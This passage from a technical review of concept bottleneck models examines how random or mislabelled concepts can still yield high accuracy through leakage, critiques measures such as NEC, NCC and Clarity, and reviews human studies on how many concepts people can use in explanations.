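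Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the same weakness a "linearity problem" in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, they combine into a single linear map from features to classes. Their linear models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, and with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. They conclude that such models ignore the concept layer. This conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a short concept list or a sparse final layer restricts which linear maps the model can build. Their random list had 2,500 strings, more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 they used, so the theorem predicts their result.

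Their remedy is to make the concept layer non-linear by setting negative values to zero. Using irrelevant concepts instead of relevant ones then lowers accuracy by about 25 points on the same 100 classes, from about 85% to about 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

### Five random concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues proposed using sparsity to control leakage. If a class has five nonzero weights, its score can combine only five directions. For five directions chosen in advance from a space of 1,024 features, the theorem's bound leaves 99.5% of the error. Srivastava and colleagues tested the idea by fitting sparse layers to random concepts. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, with LF-CBM for comparison.

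| Dataset | Backbone | Random concepts available | Random concepts, NEC = 5 | LF-CBM, NEC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 1,024 | 67.55% | 84.05% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 4,096 | 18.04% | 52.88% |
| CUB | CLIP | 512 | 25.37% | 31.35% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.49% | 60.30% |
| CUB | ResNet-18, trained on CUB | 512 | 68.91% | 53.51% |

The ImageNet result with CLIP supports the argument that tighter sparsity removes accuracy unrelated to the concepts' meaning, since random concepts reach only 18.04%, compared with their average of 39.63% over NECs from 5 to 30. The bird result in the last row contradicts it, because five random concepts per species beat LF-CBM's five named ones by 15 points and come within eight points of the ordinary black-box network.

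The backbone probably explains the difference. The ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the 200 species, and the sparse layer could choose the five most useful of 512 directions for each one. Suppose all photographs of a species have nearly the same feature vector, and the 200 vectors are unrelated. A species' standardised scores on the random concepts then resemble 512 draws from a normal distribution, and the five furthest from zero have sizes of about 3.2, 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6. If the layer gives these five concepts weights of size 1 with matching signs, the species' photographs get a class score of about 14. Their scores for the other 199 species are sums of five unrelated draws, and the highest is typically about 6, so the layer predicts the right species by a wide margin.

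Now suppose only a tenth of the variance in the scores comes from differences between species, which is closer to what a general-purpose backbone like CLIP gives. The right species' score then averages about 4.5, while the best rival still gets about 6, so the model is usually wrong. Sparsity therefore limits leakage when the class information is hard to extract from the features. It limits leakage much less when the backbone already separates the images by class, as the backbones of LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM do on CUB and ImageNet.

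The bird result shows that accuracy at an NEC of 5 can't serve as a measure of meaning, although Srivastava and colleagues use it as one. It doesn't prove that LF-CBM's concepts are meaningless. LF-CBM's list for CUB has only about 208 concepts, so its sparse layer had fewer directions to choose from, and related phrases may point in similar directions.

Wang and Paschke also object that sparsity limits how many concepts a class uses but doesn't prevent it from using another class's concepts. Their dense model explained a photograph of a cat partly with "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". They arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own concepts, so that a cat prediction depends mostly on concepts for animals. On CIFAR-10, this model reached 91.59% accuracy with real concepts and 76.46% with random phrases. This gap of 15 points is much wider than LaBo's gap of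 under two, but 76% is still high for random phrases.

### Random words at 1.5 concepts per prediction

De Santis and colleagues show most clearly that a short list of concepts need not be meaningful. They used VLG-CBM, which had lost almost no accuracy when Srivastava and colleagues restricted it to five concepts per class. They replaced its concepts for the bird photographs with random dictionary words, adding the prefix "bird" to each, as in "bird pizza", so that the object detector that labels the training images would be more likely to find something. They kept the rest of the procedure the same.

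With nonsense concept names, VLG-CBM came close to the black-box model's accuracy of 76.7% at an NCC of about 1.5, meaning that one or two nonsense concepts covered 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. The model did about equally well with its real concepts at the same NCC.

This happens because VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in photographs of the species assigned to it. If "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, the detector searches that species' 30 or so training photographs and marks the concept as present wherever it draws a confident enough box. The other 5,900 or so training photographs are labelled as not showing a bird pizza, although the detector never searched them for one. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise the species, so the final layer needs only one weight to predict it. If a concept is assigned to several species, its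 score identifies the group, and two overlapping groups may be enough to single out one species.

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against CUB's human labels. It found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct. These results support the positive labels, but the leak comes from the negative ones. If a language model lists "black mask" for the great grey shrike but not for the loggerhead, training treats every loggerhead as unmasked. The "black mask" concept can then separate the two species even though both have black masks.

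De Santis and colleagues removed the link by having the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy fell substantially with both real and random concepts, and it again depended on the length of the explanation. At low NCC, the real concepts were slightly better than the random words. They also repeated the test with their own M-CBM, where GPT-4.1 labels the images:

| Model | Short explanations | Longer explanations |
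|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, labels tied to species | random words match real concepts, near black-box accuracy | no further gain needed |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | real concepts slightly better | accuracy rises for both |
| M-CBM | real concepts clearly better (NCC of 3 to 5) | random words do about as well (NCC of 10 or more) |

For M-CBM, short explanations reduce the accuracy that random words can achieve, as Srivastava and colleagues argued. De Santis and colleagues add that a low NCC doesn't eliminate leakage, since models with random words remain far more accurate than chance.

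Using random words is a different test from using random directions, because the words may still pick out a visible pattern. When GPT-4.1 labels which photographs show a "bird pizza", for example, it may choose those with round, mottled birds. The concept score would then detect a real visual feature under an absurd name. High accuracy with random words therefore shows that the model doesn't need correct names, but its scores may still respond to something a person could recognise.

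Removing the link to species doesn't guarantee good concepts either. De Santis and colleagues measured how often a model scores an image labelled with a concept higher than one labelled without it. Guessing would give 50%. On the birds, the corrected VLG-CBM averaged 62% and M-CBM 90%. Each model's labels came from its own labelling procedure, so the figures measure whether the concepts can be learned consistently, not whether the labels are true. The corrected VLG-CBM's explanation of the great grey shrike includes "NOT large black spider" at +0.88, which is presumably true but isn't evidence that the bird is a shrike.

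### Labels that reveal the species

The 2020 models have a related problem, because all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* points out that a model could then score 100% on the concepts by recognising the species and looking up its labels, without examining a wing or a beak. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no doesn't help here, because the pattern of answers still identifies the species. A new classifier that the audit fitted to such a model's concept scores reached 69.0% accuracy with the full scores and 68.5% with rounded ones.

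The audit also estimates how much the concepts reveal by training classifiers on the human labels for each photograph instead of on images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. This isn't a strict upper limit, because the labels are noisy and an image model can measure shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. Still, accuracy above 70% requires an explanation of where the other information comes from.

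Much of it comes from outside the part that the concept describes. The audit replaced a ResNet-50, which takes in the whole photograph, with networks that compute each concept score from one small patch:

| Patch size | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

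Small patches also make some real concepts harder to detect, so not all of the lost accuracy came from leakage. But concept accuracy falls by only about five points in the second row, while species accuracy falls by 29.

Even with small patches, the scores often respond to the wrong part of the bird. In the 33 × 33 model, body concepts responded most strongly near the body in only 18% of cases. Wing, tail and body concepts mostly responded to the head, which is highly distinctive of the species. Training on labels for individual photographs raised the body figure to 46%. Blurring parts of the photographs gave a similar result. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the audit blurred the head, but scores for other concepts fell by only 0.135 when it blurred the part they describe.

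Some leakage is acceptable under the audit. A list of 112 attributes can't describe everything that distinguishes 200 species, and the extra information may make a model more useful. Leakage becomes a problem when an explanation credits that information to a named concept. A user who sees a curved beak and raises the score for "curved beak" may be adding evidence for a species, because the final layer learned to use the score that way.

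### Clarity: counting the correct names

NEC and NCC would give the same value if someone shuffled the concepts' names. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, propose a measure that would not. It combines three shares:

- Sparsity, $S$, is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image.
- Precision, $P$, is the share of active concepts that human labels mark as present in that image.
- Accuracy, $A$, is the share of images the model classifies correctly.

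Clarity is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1S+\dfrac1P+\dfrac1A}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The measure needs human concept labels for each image, which few datasets have. Panousis and Marcos use CUB, with all 312 attributes, and SUN, a collection of scenes with 102 attributes.

They compare three methods of switching concepts on and off for each image, all of which learn a gate between 0 and 1 for every concept. The $\ell_1$ method penalises the total size of the gates, the $\ell_0$ method approximates a penalty on the number of open gates, and the Bernoulli method treats each gate as a random on/off variable that is very unlikely to be on unless the data support it. The concept scores come from either CLIP's similarities or a predictor trained on the human labels. The table shows the results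 on the birds with the larger of two CLIP backbones, with sparsity converted into a number of concepts.

| Concept scores | Gates | Active concepts | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | $\ell_1$ | 8 | 17.5% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP similarity | $\ell_0$ | 51 | 15.3% | 83.2% | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 14 | 18.2% | 76.4% | 0.38 |
| trained predictor | $\ell_1$ | 18 | 47.4% | 77.3% | 0.67 |
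| trained predictor | $\ell_0$ | 49 | 33.9% | 80.0% | 0.56 |
| trained predictor | Bernoulli | 11 | 53.8% | 77.5% | 0.72 |

The two Bernoulli models have explanations of similar length and nearly the same accuracy, but the trained predictor's concepts are correct three times as often. The shortest explanations in the table list eight concepts, but a person would find only one or two of them in the photograph. CLIP's lists are only slightly more precise than attributes chosen at random, which would have a precision of about 10%.

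Panousis and Marcos also tested models that make the final layer sparse. LF-CBM had a precision of 16.9%, and two others, Post-hoc CBM and Sparse-CBM, had about 10%. These figures are probably too low, partly because, as Panousis and Marcos acknowledge, the models had to use CUB's attributes instead of their own concepts. In addition, a concept counts as active if its absolute contribution is large enough, but as correct only if it is present, so a true entry such as "NOT red breast" counts as an error. LF-CBM produces many such entries.

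Despite its name, Clarity barely reflects the length of an explanation. The best model in the table has 11 active concepts. If it had 51 with the same precision and accuracy, its Clarity would fall only from 0.72 to 0.69, because 84% of the 312 concepts would still be inactive.

Panousis and Marcos tested the measure on 50 people without special expertise. Each participant rated 30 explanations from a set of 800, which covered 100 bird photographs and eight models. Each explanation listed the active concepts, with their contributions in green or red. Participants used the concepts to judge whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" (−2) to "almost sure it's right" (+2). A model's trust score is its average rating.

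| Measure | Correlation with trust across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| precision alone | 0.94 |
| sparsity alone | 0.63 |
| accuracy alone | −0.47 |

Models with trained predictors averaged 0.79, and those based on CLIP averaged −0.03. People evidently trust an explanation more when its concepts fit the bird. But the study gives little reason to prefer Clarity to plain precision. The eight models form two groups, with average Clarity of 0.56 and 0.25, so any measure that separates the groups will correlate strongly with trust. The correlation is 0.97 with or without sparsity in the formula.

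The study also reports how strongly participants trusted the models, but not how often that trust was justified. Across these eight models, the more trusted ones tended to be slightly less accurate, although with so few models this could be chance. An explanation with correct concepts might persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

### Does shortening a list make its names more reliable?

In another experiment, Panousis and Marcos changed only the length of the list. For each bird photograph, they kept the highest-scoring concepts and retrained the classifier on them.

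| Concepts kept | Trained predictor: precision | Trained predictor: accuracy | CLIP: precision | CLIP: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.3% | 22.6% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| 8 | 75.4% | 34.1% | 21.2% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 67.6% | 47.8% | 19.2% | 34.2% |
| 32 | 54.7% | 60.7% | 17.1% | 43.2% |
| 64 | 38.3% | 70.8% | 14.1% | 50.6% |

When concept scores track the attributes, the highest scores are the most reliable, so shortening the list removes mostly wrong names. With CLIP's scores, cutting the list from 64 concepts to four raises precision only from 14% to 22%. A short list therefore suggests that the names are correct only if the concept scores are good.

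Tapli and colleagues use concentration differently, to judge a whole concept list before training. They take the 100 concepts most similar to an image, turn the similarities into shares with a softmax and compute the entropy. Expressed as an equivalent number of equal shares, the entropy for their 100 ImageNet classes is 39 with GPT-3's concepts, 90 with Roman law concepts and 96 with random strings. This measure can expose a list with no connection to the images. But for the birds, it is 74 with human-chosen attributes, barely lower than the 89 with Roman law concepts and 95 with random strings. The average also can't show which individual names are wrong.

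VLG-CBM needed only one or two concepts per prediction because each "concept" had become a detector for one species or a small group of species. A very short explanation can therefore be a warning sign, and is a reason to check whether its concepts ever appear in images of other classes.

The main advantage of a short list is that someone can check every item. M-CBM wrongly diagnosed one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma, largely because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". A dermatologist could see that the lesion had no such nests and set the score to zero, which corrected the diagnosis. The error would have been very hard to find among thousands of small contributions. But the edit would have worked just as well if the concept had a different name, because the arithmetic doesn't involve the name. Testing whether the score measures nests requires a different experiment,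 such as blurring the nests in images that have them and checking whether the score falls.

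## How many concepts people can use

How long an explanation can be and still be useful depends on the reader's task, such as checking whether each concept is really in the image, predicting the model's answer, or looking for a mistake. Researchers also often ask people which of several explanations they prefer. Longer explanations take more time to check, but their effect on the other tasks is less clear, and people don't always prefer the shortest one. Nearly all the evidence comes from crowdworkers without special training.

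### Checking 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The best-known upper limit, 32 concepts, comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to study explanations of an ordinary network that classifies photographs of scenes. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model, but the researchers fitted them afterwards to reproduce the network's answers. Each concept counted as 1 if it was in the photograph and 0 if not, so absent concepts contributed nothing.

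Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph. The web page added up the weights of the ticked concepts and showed a score for each of four possible scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The lists had 8, 16 or 32 concepts in total, shared by the four scenes. A separate group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

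A single missed concept could change the result. In the practice example, ticking "wall" and "person" gives scene 1 a score of 4.81 and scene 3 a score of 6.46. Also ticking "floor" adds 1.63 to scene 1 and subtracts 2.24 from scene 3, so scene 1 then has the higher score, 6.44 to 4.22.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visible concepts that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
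| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy at predicting the network's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With longer concept lists, people spent more time and missed more of the visible concepts, but their predictions were about equally accurate. They chose among four scenes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People did barely better with the concept lists than with the example photographs, which took less time.

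The accuracy figures for the concept lists reflect how accurately participants ticked concepts, not how well they understood the explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues had a computer score each scene from the concepts a participant had ticked, and they counted the highest-scoring scene as that participant's prediction. They also used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would give the network's answer, so every wrong prediction came from a mistake in ticking.

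The concepts that a longer list adds often have small weights, so missing them matters less, which helps explain why accuracy stayed the same while recognition fell. In one of the 32-concept examples, the weights for one scene range from 2.73 for "skyscraper" to 0.07 for "mountain". The extra concepts can also make up for a mistake on a more important one.

The fall in recognition may not be due to length alone. The list in that example includes "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are probably harder to spot than a wall or the sky. The groups were also small, with 25 people each for 8 and 16 concepts and 50 for 32. If the published standard deviations describe differences between participants, the fall from 71.7% to 56.8% is a little over twice its standard error, but the changes from 8 to 16 concepts and from 16 to 32 are each indistinguishable from chance. By the same calculation,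 a ten-point drop in prediction accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts could have gone undetected.

### Why the limit is 32

In the second part of the study, participants saw examples of explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. A bar chart showed how often explanations of each length gave the network's answer, which was more often for longer ones. Participants then chose the length they preferred:

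| Preferred length | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| up to 4 concepts | 12% (the remainder) |
| up to 8 | 28% |
| up to 16 | 33% |
| up to 32 | 21% |
| up to 64 | 6% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise that 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and they recommend staying under 32. But the same answers could support a limit of 16, since 73% chose 16 or fewer, or a limit between 32 and 64, since the study offered no option in between.

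The limit of 32 is therefore based mainly on preference and effort. Prediction accuracy did not fall at 32 concepts, and nobody had to check a list of 64. The 32-concept group saw five photographs each instead of ten because the full set was too long and overwhelming, which is some further evidence about effort.

Participants' preferences also depend on the bar chart. One participant chose 16 concepts because the differences in correctness seemed smaller there than at other lengths. With a different model, longer explanations might improve correctness more, and the same person might choose 32.

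A limit on these lists is also hard to compare with a limit on weights per class. The 32 concepts were the total for four scenes, and a single scene could use far fewer. In the practice example, one scene's score depended on eight concepts and another's on two. A concept bottleneck model with 32 weights per class gives each class its own set, so comparing four classes could involve up to 128 concepts.

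### Predicting the answer from five features

Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict a model's behaviour from part of its final layer. The model was an ImageNet classifier with either a dense or a sparse final layer on the same unnamed features. Participants saw pictures illustrating five randomly chosen features that the layer used for one class, and the weight of each feature. They were not told the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs matched the class best. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class.

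People chose the correct photograph 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% with the dense one, when guessing would give 33.33%. Hiding the class name prevented them from simply choosing the photograph that looked most like, say, a quill. The result also held when the correct photograph did not show the target class, so people were learning something about the model.

This is good evidence that a few features reveal more about a sparse layer than about a dense one. But it doesn't show that people understand short lists better than long ones, because both groups saw five features. The sparse layer used about 20 features per class, so five accounted for a substantial part of its score. The dense layer used 2,048, and under the normal model used earlier, even the five largest would hold only about 1% of the total. This fits the pruning tests, where keeping only a dense layer's largest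 weights often failed to reproduce its decisions.

Researchers could test the effect of explanation length by showing some people five of the sparse layer's features and others ten or all twenty. Those shown more features might make better predictions because they would know more about the model, or worse ones if the extra features confused them.

Two newer evaluations also test whether explanations help people or language models predict a classifier's answer, but they compare explanation methods rather than lengths. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles themselves, then used one method's concept explanations to predict the model's output. They also rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanations were.

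*ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of human participants, which allows far larger experiments. Some of the explanations it tests draw on 500 concepts, but the prompts include only those with a normalised importance above 0.05, to keep them simple. Researchers could use language models to compare many explanation lengths with little effort. However, the models don't get tired or bored as people do, so a length that suits them might not suit a person.

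### Longer rules and longer equations

Older experiments varied the size of the model directly. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules that matched symptoms to medicines, or situations to foods. The patients and diners were imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out the model's recommendation, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact would make a right suggestion wrong or a wrong one right.

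Each additional rule added about one second to people's response time, so going from two rules to ten added eight or nine seconds. Over the same range, people's ratings of the task's difficulty rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy showed no clear trend. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suspect that participants therefore responded to any added difficulty by taking longer. The paper's text and its table disagree about whether the effect on time was statistically significant for the medicines or for the foods, but the effect was in the same direction for both. The earlier *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) also found large effects on response time and much smaller ones on accuracy.

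Other features of the task mattered more than the number of rules. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would affect the answer than to work out the recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A new intermediate idea, such as a combination of symptoms that several rules refer to, added about six seconds. People were slower when the combination had its own name and definition than when it was written out in each rule. So merging twelve synonymous concepts into one may save a reader little time if the new label needs explaining, though a familiar word like "colourful" should avoid this problem.

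*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used linear models, which are closer to a final layer of concepts. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Each participant's model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and only some participants could see the coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the two models predicted the same price for nearly every apartment.

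People were best at predicting what price the model would give when it had two features and they could see the coefficients. They were worst when it had eight features and they could see the coefficients, worse than people who saw no coefficients. The comparison that ranked this version last was unplanned, but the result appeared in both experiments that measured it.

Eight is therefore too many if people have to do the arithmetic themselves. To reproduce the longer model's price exactly, they had to multiply each of eight coefficients by its feature value and add the results. A contribution is a coefficient already multiplied by its feature value, and an explanation can also show the total, so the same person might follow eight contributions more easily than eight coefficients. This comparison would be especially useful for concept bottleneck models, whose explanations show contributions,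 sometimes next to the predicted class.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

A short explanation doesn't always help people find errors, even though they can check every item. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The price was far too high because the model added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination. Seeing the coefficients should have made the problem easy to spot, but people who saw them corrected the price less than people who didn't.

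This happened in all four experiments except the third, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

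Reducing a model from eight features to two had no strong effect on how well people corrected its errors. Warnings about unusual inputs and independent first estimates look more useful than a shorter list. For example, a doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's concepts, and the program could flag a photograph that looks unusual compared with the training data.

The apartment model had the correct number of bathrooms but valued them badly, whereas many errors in a concept bottleneck model are in the concepts themselves. If an image model lists "black mask" for a bird without one, a person can compare the concept with the photograph. A short list may help more with this kind of error, but the Clarity study can't show whether it does, because it measured trust rather than error detection.

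### Preferring an explanation

Srivastava and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare the top five concepts from VLG-CBM with the top five from another model. They used 200 photographs for each comparison and collected three ratings per photograph. A rating of 5 meant VLG-CBM's explanation was strongly more reasonable, 3 meant the two were equally reasonable, and 1 meant the other model's was strongly more reasonable.

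VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV, both with a standard deviation of 1.54. With 600 ratings per comparison, an average of 3.33 is unlikely to be chance if the ratings are independent, but the preference is modest. The standard deviation is higher than the 1.41 that would result if all five ratings were equally common, which means that people often gave strong preferences in opposite directions.

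All of the lists had five concepts, so the study provides little evidence about whether people prefer short explanations. VLG-CBM's concepts may have fitted the birds better, or people may have disliked LF-CBM's frequent NOT entries. People could also find five concepts reasonable without knowing how much of the class score those concepts left out.

*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) argues that a longer explanation may be more convincing than a shorter one if everything else is equal. That could encourage people to accept a wrong answer. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of medical decision support, which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or missing explanations prevented this over-reliance but reduced trust.

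Detail can also help. Lage and colleagues describe another study in which more complete explanations were important for people to understand how a recommendation system worked. Someone learning how a model behaves may therefore need a longer explanation than someone checking one prediction.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

The most common limits on explanation length in research on concept bottleneck models did not come from experiments on it. Srivastava and colleagues justify their average of five weights per class by reasoning that people can recognise an object from several important visual features, while models may use tens or hundreds. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether five concepts work better for people than three or ten.

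Oikarinen and colleagues also used their judgement to choose the older range of 25 to 35 weights per class. Neither choice is unreasonable, and a shared number makes models easier to compare. But a model's accuracy with five concepts isn't necessarily its accuracy with the largest number of concepts people can understand.

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) restate their earlier limit of 32 more broadly, writing that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32. They use 16 in their main experiments. Their original experiment supports the weaker claim that few crowdworkers would choose 64 concepts over a shorter list.

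Another possible argument for a low limit is a 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage and colleagues mention it as a reason to expect some limit on the size of explanations. It applies less directly to a list on a screen, because the reader can look back at earlier items. One remembered item can also stand for several details.

### A gradual decline, depending on the task

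The experiments fit a gradual decline better than a sharp threshold. The median times that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured are close to a straight line. For $n$ concepts, the time in seconds is about

$$T(n)\approx 8+1.2\,n$$

At this rate, checking five concepts takes 14 seconds and checking 30 takes 44. Checking all 10,000 of LaBo's bird concepts would take more than three hours. The formula doesn't determine how many concepts are too many, because that depends on how much time a correct answer is worth. Forty-four seconds may be too long to spend sorting a holiday photograph but acceptable for checking a possible melanoma.

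The formula also applies only if the reader has to check every concept. Explanations from concept bottleneck models usually list the largest contributions first, so a reader can stop early. A long list then takes little extra time to use if the first few entries account for most of the score. If the score is spread over hundreds of concepts, a reader who stops early misses most of it, and reading further takes too long. A running total beside the list would show readers how much of the score they had covered.

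The number of concepts people can use depends on the task. For predicting the model's answer, it also depends on whether a person or a computer adds up the weights. People struggled with eight visible coefficients, but when a computer did the addition, predictions based on the concepts people ticked were no worse with 32 concepts than with 8. For finding mistakes, the number of features mattered less than whether people looked carefully at the case itself.

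Expertise could raise or lower the limits. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that knowledge of machine learning would not affect how well people recognise concepts, but that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more correct. Knowledge of the subject is a separate factor, since an experienced birdwatcher can tell a rufous belly from a red one at a glance, while a beginner may get it wrong however short the list is.

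Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers but analysed the answers of only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Studies like this cover people who already handle simple logic well but have no special knowledge of the subject, so their results may also be a poor guide to experts. A useful experiment with dermatologists would vary the number of concepts in real diagnoses and measure how many of the model's mistakes they correct and how many of its correct answers they wrongly change.
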